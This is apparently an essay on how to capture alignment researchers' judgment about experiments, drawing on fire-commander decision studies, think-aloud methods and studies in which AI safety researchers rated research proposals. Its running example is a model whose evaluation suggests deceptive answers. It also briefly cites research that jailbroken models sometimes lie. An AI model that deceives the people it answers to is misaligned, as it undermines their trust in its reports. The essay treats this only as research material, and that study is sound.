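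For an analyst, the most promising detail was that the theorist John Wentworth had recently begun explaining his mathematics at a whiteboard to a colleague, who asked for examples and why a given approach had or hadn't worked. After about a month, Wentworth estimated that this made him two to five times as productive at theoretical work. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that some researchers would welcome being questioned while they work. The colleague was already asking some of the questions an analyst would ask, so someone would only have had to record the answers.

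*Big Picture AI Safety* began from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Its author interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions were about:

- what the first human-level AI would look like, and when it might arrive;
- whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how;
- what the AI safety community would have done in a world where it prevented one;
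- which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most;
- what mistakes the community had made.

The author deliberately avoided technical detail. The question about research directions comes closest to research judgment, but respondents mostly answered it with whole areas, such as interpretability or governance. Someone can think interpretability is the best area without knowing which of two interpretability experiments to run. Nobody from MIRI, a historically influential AI safety organisation that many respondents criticised, was available to take part.

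In the largest project, an interviewer spoke with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. The analysts labelled only three of them as already working on alignment. In each conversation, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, then asked whether the researcher found them valid. Five or six months later, the interviewer emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

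The reply rate is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit researchers, but the lasting effect suggests that an interviewer who argues for a position may change the judgment they came to record.

Other projects have covered similar topics. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports a 2022 survey meant to guide software development for alignment researchers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers for their views on automated research, its risks and possible red lines, then grouped the answers into themes.

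### Disagreements about research proposals

The closest thing to formal elicitation came from a project to build a test for AI models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts describing a research problem. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues recorded and transcribed the discussions.

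Before discussion, when researchers from different pairs each preferred one of two proposals, they chose the same one 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement fell slightly, to 49 percent. Agreement on judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence rose from 59 to 68 percent, but with fewer than 80 comparisons at each stage, that rise could be due to chance.

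This complicates planning a CTA, because colleagues' ratings are one of the usual ways to identify experts. The result may partly reflect the task, though, since researchers sometimes rated proposals outside their own areas and the proposals were only about a page long.

The reasons for the disagreements are more useful than the scores. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one was unaware of relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix either problem. In another 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

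One pair of researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. One defended it as a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival plan, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Neither changed their ranking, but each had given a reason that the other could examine. Disagreement with a colleague seems to draw out a researcher's reasons well, perhaps better than polite questions from an outsider.

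Baig and colleagues also turned some judgments into written rules. Their instructions for the AI model that screened draft proposals included criteria from joint grading sessions with experienced alignment researchers. The instructions also listed common flaws, such as proposing to study a failure that nobody has evidence of, or planning an experiment whose result would not change what anyone does next. A novice could check for both flaws immediately, but would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

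Most AI models predicted the researchers' preferences somewhat better with the written scoring guide than without any help. But on 92 pairs chosen for clear preferences, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. For 38 of those pairs, the reference answer was a single researcher's preference, so some of the models' errors may reflect that person's taste.

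All of these judgments were about written plans. Nobody had to spend four months on the proposal they preferred or explain why they had dropped a project of their own.

### What a rule for giving up leaves out

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda gives unusually specific advice on when to drop a line of work. He tells beginners who are exploring to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Once they move on to bigger projects, he advises them to work in sprints of one to two weeks and change direction after each sprint unless the project feels "truly promising".

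A time limit is easier to follow than a suggestion to trust one's instincts, but a novice with the 19 deceptive answers would still need to know much more to apply the limit.

| What the novice lacks | Question to ask the expert | Where it comes up in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for having learned nothing | Does ruling out an explanation count as learning? | Two hours of reading show that the 19 conversations share no opening line |
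| Cue for a dead end | How do you tell a bad approach from a bug in the code? | An interpretability tool finds no difference between the model before and after fine-tuning |
| Cue for a promising project | What do you see in the results, apart from feeling excited? | The rise appears again in a second fine-tuned copy, but is smaller |
| Threshold for time | Do the two hours include waiting for a training run? | Fine-tuning a fresh copy on harmless text takes a day |
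| Threshold for number of approaches | How different must two approaches be to count separately? | The researcher has tried three wordings of the same test prompt |
| Exception for the stage of work | Does the limit still apply when you are testing a definite hypothesis? | A fair comparison needs five more training runs |
| Exception for high stakes | Which results deserve more time even when progress is slow? | The developer plans to release the model next month |

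Nanda answers some of this in another post, *My Research Process*. He suggests asking how to find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, then running quick, rough experiments to test the assumptions behind it. He accepts slower, more conclusive experiments later in a project. He also warns that people who constantly switch directions learn nothing, and that different people need opposite advice, since some spend too long on unproductive tangents while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity.

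Nanda thinks his readers probably know which type they are, but a novice may not. He also says that a mentor's pressure to change direction can be extremely valuable, which suggests that people often can't apply the rule to themselves.

Nanda might not be able to fill in the rest of the table by writing more, because he may not notice how he sets some of these limits. But he has posted videos of his exploratory research, so an analyst could time how long he stays with an approach and then ask him about the moments when he left one.

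## Whether researchers choose experiments by recognition or by comparison

Psychologists have rival theories of how skilled people decide, and an interviewer who adopts one has largely chosen which questions to ask. For example, an analyst who has watched Nanda drop one approach for another might ask him, "Which alternatives did you weigh?" The analyst is then assuming that he weighed some, and if he didn't, he may make a few up. An analyst who instead asks "What did you notice just before you stopped?" is assuming that he reacted to something, when he may have been working down a list.

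### Recognising what to do

The recognition-primed decision model (RPD) is the theory that experts recognise a situation as typical, think of one workable action and test it mentally. The model and the CDM came from the same US Army project on fire commanders, and the CDM's probes follow the parts of the model.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) draws on interviews with 26 fire officers, averaging 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers had expected the officers to compare at least two options. Most reported that they had not compared options and did not feel they had been making decisions.

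The researchers found 156 decision points, which they defined as points where at least two options existed, even if the officer had seen only one. At 127 of these (81 percent), the officer matched the situation to a familiar type or, in three cases, to a particular earlier incident. The officer compared options at 18 and put together a new option for an unfamiliar situation at 11. Officers made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute.

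In a later account, *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) describes three variants of RPD. In the simplest, a commander recognizes a kind of fire he has met many times, so he knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, what goal is reasonable and what people typically do. He then takes the typical action without appearing to make a choice. Klein thinks this is probably the most common variant. He still calls it a decision because a less experienced person might have done something else.

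If the situation is unclear or an expectation fails, the commander has to work out what is happening, often by building a story that fits the facts. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been hitting the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His expectation included a cue and a time limit, and a novice needs both to follow Nanda's two-hour rule.

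In the remaining variant, the commander understands the situation but isn't sure that the typical action will work, so he imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he tries to fix it, and if he can't, he moves on to the next most typical action. One officer found a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. The standard harness fastens from the front, but she was face down, and he saw that turning her would be dangerous. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason, and couldn't think of a simple new way to use it. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind.

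All this took him less than a minute, and he never compared two options. But the belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he should have tied a plain rope to her wrists. RPD explains how an expert finds a workable option in time, but the expert may still miss a better one.

One case closely resembles the alignment researcher's "it looked off". A firefighter sprayed what seemed to be the heart of a house fire, with little effect, and noticed that the house was getting extremely hot and very quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues concluded that the cue was a mismatch, because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not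 match each other as they normally would. The interviewers had to infer this cue from his story because he had not given it as his reason.

Much of the study depends on inference of this kind. Officers could seldom name an alternative, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one. Nobody formally checked whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. The report also gives the number of comparisons as 18 in one place and 16 in another. In the study's favour, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they couldn't find it. But they could not have distinguished an officer who compared two options in five seconds and then forgot doing so from one who recognised the answer.

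Later work supports the theory fairly well. Klein reports that RPD described between 50 and 95 percent of the decisions made by experienced people in several occupations, including design engineers, who were under little time pressure. He and his colleagues also tested the quality of experts' first ideas by giving 16 skilled chess players four positions each and recording the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves, about a sixth, worth playing. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were among those 20, far more than expected by chance, though more than a third of the first moves were still poor.

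### Searching for a hypothesis and an experiment

Unlike a fire commander, who acts to put out a fire, a researcher usually acts to find something out. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar proposed that discovery is a search through two sets of possibilities, the hypotheses that might be true and the experiments that someone might run. What a person finds in one set guides the search in the other.

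They tested the idea with BigTrak, a toy robot tank that people program by pressing keys. Dunbar and Klahr (1988) report a version of the work in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, in which 20 undergraduates learned every key except the one marked RPT, for "repeat". They then had to discover, while thinking aloud, what the number typed after RPT did. Seventeen began by assuming that it set how many times something would repeat. It actually sets how many of the preceding instructions the tank repeats, and the tank repeats them only once. For example, after a program of three instructions, "RPT 2" makes the tank repeat the last two.

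Students could learn almost nothing from some experiments with the RPT key. If a program has only one instruction, "RPT 1" and "RPT 2" produce a result that fits nearly all the hypotheses students commonly proposed. If the program has three or more different instructions, and the number after RPT is larger than 1 but smaller than the program's length, the result fits only the correct hypothesis. Anyone who had listed the hypotheses could have worked this out before running an experiment.

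Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, taking about 20 minutes on average. Seven of the 20, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Theorists, gave up the idea that the number was a counter after enough failures, then searched their memories for something else it could be. The other 13, the Experimenters, stopped proposing hypotheses and varied the program until they saw a revealing result. Across all 20 students, 28 percent of experiments had no stated hypothesis, and for those experiments an interviewer's question "what were you testing?" would have had no true answer.

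Dunbar and Klahr then asked ten other students to list the ways the key might work before trying it. Five thought of the correct rule, and all ten confirmed or discovered it after an average of 5.7 experiments. Students in the first group had run about 18 programs each. The groups were small and the listing took time, but it is probably worthwhile in language model research, where experiments take longer than key presses.

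BigTrak is easy to investigate because it has one correct rule and the tank shows the result within seconds. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) brought the theory closer to real research by adding two searches, one for a way of representing the data and one for a type of experiment. In the invented case, the researcher may get further by sorting the 19 answers by opening line than by labelling them "deceptive" or "honest". Choosing between an evaluation and an interpretability tool means choosing a type of experiment. An interviewer who asked only about hypotheses could miss both decisions.

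### Comparing experiments by expected information

A researcher can also compare experiments explicitly, by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty and how long it would take. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If someone gives an explanation probability p, their uncertainty about it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it.

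Suppose the researcher in the invented case thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rise in deceptive answers is an artifact, which is an uncertainty of H(0.6), or 0.97 bits. The researcher could rescore the answers under a stricter rule, which would take half a day and give the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the rise is an artifact. Or the researcher could fine-tune several fresh copies of the model on harmless text and have people score the results, which would take five days and be right 99 percent of the time.

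| | Half-day test | Five-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an artifact if the result points to one | 93% | 99.3% |
| Probability of an artifact if the result points to a real rise | 14% | 1.5% |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.46 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Expected information | 0.51 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Expected information per day | 1.0 bits | 0.18 bits |

The five-day test is better evidence, but the half-day test gives more than five times as much information per day, so it should normally come first. If the two tests' errors are independent, running the five-day test afterwards would add about 0.40 bits, or only 0.08 bits per day. It could still be worth doing, because bits measure uncertainty and not the consequences of being wrong. If the developer plans to release the model next month, a 14 percent chance of being wrong may be far too high.

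The calculation also depends on judgments that the researcher has to make separately. If the researcher were already 95 percent sure of an artifact, the half-day test would yield only 0.12 bits. An interviewer who expects the researcher to have compared experiments should therefore ask how likely each explanation seemed, how often the test misleads and how long it takes. The last two answers are fairly easy to check against records of past tests.

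A more serious weakness is that the true explanation may not be on the list. For instance, the model in the invented example may have become worse at facts. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) discusses simulations of several ways to choose experiments, including picking those on which current theories disagree, which is similar to the calculation above. The simulations scored the resulting theories both on the data gathered along the way and on representative samples of everything there was to learn. The conclusion was that "theoretically motivated experiment choice is potentially damaging for science", in a way that is hard for researchers using it to notice. The alternative was random sampling. Simulated scientists are a weak guide to real ones, but it takes little time to read a few of the 100 conversations at random as well as the 19 suspicious ones.

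### Which research decisions fit which theory

Klein expects people to rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short, conditions keep changing and goals are vague. He expects them to compare options when they have to justify a choice, settle a disagreement, find the best option or do a lot of computation. One of his examples of comparison is deciding which areas of research to fund.

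Quick checks and debugging fit RPD well. A researcher who has seen many broken evaluations notices that several answers stop mid-sentence and checks the length limit. The result arrives within minutes and a wrong guess does little harm, so the first workable idea is good enough. The reverse engineers Votipka and colleagues interviewed seem to have worked this way when they recognised patterns in code. For decisions like these, the interviewer should ask about cues and expectations and shouldn't press for alternatives.

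RPD poorly describes how researchers choose projects that take months. Few people have finished enough such projects to recognise a new one as a familiar type. Researchers also have time to compare options, their colleagues want reasons, and a project needs to be more than workable when choosing it means giving up another. The fire study includes a similar case, a blaze at an oil pumping station that lasted almost a week. The local officers had never dealt with anything like it, and they made many of their decisions over several hours, in consultation. They relied on recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points, compared options at 8, and had to invent options at 4.

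Choosing the next experiment falls between recognition and comparison. A researcher might think of the half-day rescoring at once, then imagine each possible result and ask what it would prove, much as the highway officer tested a harness in his head. Another might list explanations first. It would be safest to let the researcher tell the whole story before asking any questions, as was done with the fire officers, and then choose questions that suit how the decision seems to have been made.

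A theory can also accurately describe how people choose without giving anyone a reason to choose that way. Some researchers probably do pick four-month projects because one idea excites them and they see nothing wrong with it. They would be choosing by recognition, but with little chance to have corrected the judgment they rely on.

### When intuition deserves to be recorded

Klein worked on this problem with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds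 out whether he read them correctly. Public signs are unlikely to reliably predict a share price, because traders would already have acted on them.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. When Dunbar and Klahr gave the BigTrak problem to 22 children, only two found the rule, but 14 said they were certain they had found it.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A researcher who drops every project that feels unpromising has a milder problem, because they never learn which ones would have worked and may grow more confident in that feeling.

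Expertise is also usually uneven. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. An alignment researcher might be very good at noticing a broken scoring rule but very bad at choosing projects, so an analyst has to consider each type of decision separately. Scientists' intuitions can fail even when they know the rule. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics and research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various studies needed, and their intuitive answers were wrong. For choosing a sample size, a learner should have the formula rather than a record of an expert's thinking.

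Recent measurements suggest that experts' predictions of which research idea will work are untrustworthy, at least when they have only a description to go on. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 language-model researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Using only the most accurate person on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised accuracy to just 60 percent.

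With 45 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the accuracy of the majority verdict runs from about 35 to 63 percent, so the experts may have had slight skill. Individual experts sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, which is only a little more than chance would produce. Five people tossing coins would do so 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

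Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs, labelled only with which idea had won. With the help of a literature search, the model was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs, and on 64 percent of the 45 pairs that the experts saw, which were harder. So there are regularities to learn, but the experts had presumably lacked the chance to learn them, since nobody sees the outcomes of thousands of paired ideas in a career. If experts do no better than chance at a judgment, eliciting it preserves an error. For example, on a set of pairs in which the more mathematical idea had failed, the experts often picked it anyway. An interviewer who had asked them for cues might well have written down "mathematically sophisticated" and passed it on to novices as a sign of promise.

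TasteVal came closer to measuring daily research, because its experts could learn from each result before choosing again. Jaffe and Sherburn picked tasks with quick feedback, so the experts used the kind of judgment that Kahneman and Klein would trust most. But the results can't show how much that judgment helped. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task only if an expert could far outdo a deliberately weak solution, used the best of at least two attempts as the human score, and had no comparison group that chose experiments at random.

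A fairer test would also run the experiments that a researcher rejects. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this with AI agents in place of human experts. Each agent read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a set threshold, and ranked them. Separate AI models then attempted all 415 experiments, each limited to 45 minutes on one processor. The agents' first choices were better than random picks at matching the experiment that AI auditors valued most. However, Kanke could not show that the ranking was better than taking the experiment each agent had written down first.

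An alignment team could give its own researchers the same exercise before interviewing them, at least for experiments that require as few resources as these. A researcher who correctly predicts the better of two experiments 75 percent of the time needs roughly 30 predictions to have a good chance of showing that this isn't luck, while one who is right 60 percent of the time needs closer to 200.

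## Thinking aloud while doing research

A think-aloud protocol records what people say while they are still deciding, whereas people who describe a past decision already know how it turned out. The students who experimented with the BigTrak toy thought aloud, as did those who debugged a program with ChatGPT. If an alignment researcher did the same, an analyst could hear which explanation came to mind first, before a later result made it look obvious or foolish.

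### What people can put into words

The theory behind the method comes from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, whose *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) starts from a widely shared model of memory. In this model, whatever a person is attending to is held in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items. Some of it passes into long-term memory, but storing a new item takes about eight to ten seconds, and a later search may miss it or bring back something similar instead. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what is in short-term memory at the time, but not what never entered it.

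Recognition mostly bypasses short-term memory, which would explain Polanyi's observation that people can recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. Ericsson and Simon compare automated knowledge to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster than one interpreted line by line but leaves no intermediate results to inspect. A novice may therefore be able to describe a step that an expert can't.

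Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much extra work a person does before speaking:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 says "315" on reaching it. This should neither change the work nor slow it down.
- At Level 2, the thought is an image or a position, and the person has to find words for it. This may slow the work and leave gaps, but the thoughts should come in the same order.
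- At Level 3, the person has to select, explain or infer something, such as the reason for a move. This can change the thinking itself.

An alignment researcher reading test conversations would mostly speak at Level 1, and one describing a plot of a model's internal activity at Level 2. Answering "Why did you suspect the prompt?" requires Level 3. So does following a request to mention every sign of an artifact, because the researcher must keep checking their thoughts against the request. Ericsson and Simon make the same point about drivers asked to report every traffic hazard.

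### Whether speaking changes the work

Reactivity is a change in performance caused by reporting on it. In a 1973 experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer.

Asking for reasons had a different effect. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and asked some of them to state a reason for every move. Those people found shorter solutions and did much better on a harder version later. Wilder and Harvey then found that people improved just as much when they stated their reasons silently, so the benefit apparently came from having to find a reason.

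*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons of groups that spoke their thoughts with groups that worked silently, covering nearly 3,500 participants. The average correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than those who worked silently. All forms of reporting tended to take extra time.

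Ericsson had a stake in this result, but it fits the experiments fairly well. Although the average effect is near zero, some experiments have found that speaking aloud makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. Equal scores also don't prove that people had the same thoughts while doing the task. The warning about explanations is better supported. An analyst who keeps asking for reasons is likely to make the researcher work more carefully than usual, which is useful in a lesson but makes the record of how the researcher decides less accurate.

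### The identical stockings

The best-known objection is that people don't know why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* retells one of their experiments. Researchers in a shopping mall pretended to run a consumer survey and asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

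Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explaining a choice often offer a plausible theory of why someone would make it, without consulting any memory of their own thinking. A researcher could likewise say they distrusted a result because of its small sample when the real reason was that it contradicted their last paper.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had mostly asked for information that memory couldn't supply. Some questions came too late, and others were easy to answer by guessing, such as why a participant supposed they had taken more electric shock than average. Some asked people why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, a comparison they couldn't have been making at the time. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, which is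 what people report when they think aloud.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who cite the stocking study as evidence that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about.

Ericsson and Simon's reply convincingly defends what people say while they work, but it doesn't help with what they leave out. A shopper thinking aloud at the table would probably not have mentioned position either, because position seems to have influenced the choice without drawing attention. The researchers detected this influence only by comparing many shoppers. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so an analyst should not assume that a factor missing from a protocol had no influence.

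### Running a session

The analyst first needs a task that draws on the skill being studied and that the person can talk through. Chess players can't think aloud in a match, because their opponents would hear their plans. Adriaan de Groot instead showed players positions from unfamiliar games and asked for the best next move. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, report that success at choosing the best move is closely related to tournament skill. An alignment team could give a researcher the logs and results of a project they haven't seen and ask what to do next. Keeping colleagues out of the room would help, since people hold back many thoughts in company.

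Before the session, the analyst lists the steps and explanations that someone might reasonably consider. A coder can then see which ones the speaker never mentioned.

The analyst asks the speaker to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Many people, especially students, explain anyway, so Ericsson and Simon recommend practice tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Good practice speech comes in fragments, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". The speaker has multiplied 36 by 4, then by 20, and only has to add the results. If the speaker explains how to do the multiplication instead, the analyst should repeat the instruction and set another problem.

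When the speaker falls silent, the analyst says something neutral, such as "keep talking", because a question like "What do you make of that graph?" would direct attention to the graph. In an online study described in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), software checked every 20 seconds and asked quiet participants to say more. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts contained nothing relevant to the task.

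As soon as the task ends, the analyst can ask the person to report everything they remember thinking, while some of it is still in short-term memory. The analyst asks about reasons afterward.

The analyst then transcribes the recording, including false starts, and divides the transcript into segments, each usually a phrase that expresses one thought. Two people separately give each segment a code from an agreed list. They should code only what the speaker said, even if what was left unsaid seems obvious.

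### A coded example

The protocol below is invented. The researcher from the invented case has opened the 19 conversations that the evaluation scored as deceptive, and 15 of them begin with the same line.

| Segment | Invented speech | Code | Coder's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "okay, nineteen… let's see" | Monitoring | Keeps the work going but adds nothing about the problem |
| 2 | "'As we discussed'… same opening as the last two" | Cue | Picks out something in the data |
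| 3 | "could be the prompt" | Hypothesis | Gives a possible cause |
| 4 | "how many of the fine ones start like that" | Test | Proposes a check |
| – | Types for 20 seconds, then hears a reminder to keep talking | None | No speech to code |
| 5 | "forty-five out of eighty-one" | Result | Reads off an outcome |
| 6 | "so no, not only that" | Evaluation | Judges the hypothesis by the result |
| 7 | "'I can't speak to that right now'… and again here" | Cue | Picks out repeated wording |
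| 8 | "it isn't lying, it's just mush" | Evaluation | Judges whether "deceptive" fits |
| 9 | "maybe the scorer hates mush" | Hypothesis | Gives a new possible cause |
| 10 | "then the old model's vague ones would get marked too" | Prediction | Says what should follow if the hypothesis is true |
| 11 | "pull those up first" | Test | Chooses the next check |
| 12 | "not retraining yet" | Option put off | Mentions an alternative and postpones it |

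Suppose a second coder calls segment 8 a cue and segment 10 a hypothesis, and agrees about the rest. The coders agree on 10 of 12 segments, or 83 percent, but they would sometimes have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Given how often each coder used each code, they would have agreed on 14.6 percent of segments by chance, so:

κ = (0.833 − 0.146) / (1 − 0.146) = 0.80

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Twelve segments are too few to judge a set of codes, but the disagreements show which code definitions need revising.

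Segment 7 is the useful find, because a novice could learn from it to look for that wording, or for noncommittal answers generally, before accepting that a model has become deceptive. Segments 11 and 12 contain a decision point, where the researcher puts off the retraining without giving a reason. A coder may want to write "too slow", which is probably right, but the researcher didn't say it. The analyst should note the time and ask for the reason at the end.

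The protocol also records a slightly hasty judgment. After segment 6, the researcher does not return to the prompt, although the opening line may still be part of the problem. The evaluation scored 15 of the 60 conversations with the shared opening as deceptive (25 percent), compared with 4 of the other 40 (10 percent).

### Experts and novices designing experiments

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) used thinking aloud to find out which research skills are specific to one field and which carry over to others. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six who worked in social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates who had never taken a course in psychology research methods. The two groups of psychologists had similar publication records, except for publications on memory.

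Everyone worked on the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. Schunn and Anderson offered two explanations. One was that each session ties the material to the surroundings and mood at the time, so spread-out sessions create more varied ties, and one of these is more likely to match the situation at the test. The other was that people forget material more slowly when they have encountered it at long intervals, because they are likely to need it again much later.

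Participants tested these explanations in a computer-simulated laboratory. They could set the number of study sessions, the gaps between them, the type of test, the delay before it, and the surroundings for each of studying and testing. They spent up to 40 minutes designing experiments, predicting the results of each and then seeing simulated results. Schunn and Anderson divided the undergraduates into a higher and a lower half by mathematics score, to see whether general ability might explain any differences.

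| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Undergraduates, higher maths scores (14) | Undergraduates, lower maths scores (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking three rules for choosing sensible values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
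| Ran an experiment with every score above 90% or every score below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Both groups of psychologists designed experiments to test the theories, chose values far enough apart to show a difference, ignored small random variations and based their conclusions on the results. Schunn and Anderson counted these as general skills. The psychologists did far better on the general skills overall than the undergraduates, whose mathematics scores made little difference to how they did.

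The memory researchers did better at choices that required knowledge of memory. They varied the type of test more often, because they knew that many memory effects appear on only some tests. They also kept the gaps between sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, where one of the theories made its most telling predictions. They were also the only group to entirely avoid experiments in which everyone remembered nearly everything or nearly nothing, though the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

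One skill, keeping experiments simple, appeared only among the psychologists from other areas, who varied one or two things at a time. The memory researchers ran fewer, more complicated experiments and could still interpret them. The undergraduates also ran complicated experiments, but they reported effects that weren't there about as often as they found real interactions between variables. An analyst who studied only the memory researchers might teach novices to run complicated experiments before they can interpret them.

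Most of these measures came from what participants did on the computer. Their spoken remarks indicated whether they had the theories in mind, and their choices supported what they said. Undergraduates who mentioned a theory during their first experiment tended to vary the factors the theories were about, which were the gaps, the delay and the surroundings while studying. The others mostly varied the number of sessions, which was the first setting on the screen. David Feldon has since tested how accurately researchers describe their own strategies.

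The percentages are rough because the groups had only four and six people. Schunn and Anderson also marked differences as notable when chance would produce them up to one time in five, partly to avoid overlooking differences between the two groups of psychologists. All the experts were psychologists, so some of the "general" skills may not carry over to other fields.

An earlier study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), similarly found that when experts worked outside their own field, the form of their reasoning stayed intact but its content was worse. Schunn and Anderson describe the task as designing a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists who didn't study the senses planned the study systematically, and their designs were often logical but unlikely to work in practice.

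If alignment research is similar, a newcomer with a background in experimental science already has many of the general skills, so an analyst with a few hours of an expert's time should spend them on the skills specific to the field. One example is predicting when an evaluation will be so easy or so hard that every model gets the same score.

### Coding protocols with language models

Coding is slow, so classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants. Wurgaft and colleagues automated it. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the player's calculations in order. After exclusions, the researchers had 4,947 attempts from 541 people.

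To check the diagrams, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes, or about ten minutes per attempt. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models they tried, took less than two hours and cost $74. Wurgaft and colleagues measured agreement by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's diagram into another's. Every model agreed less with the two humans than the humans did with each other, although the best models came fairly close. Two of those were open-weight models, which a company can run on its own computers if the recordings are confidential.

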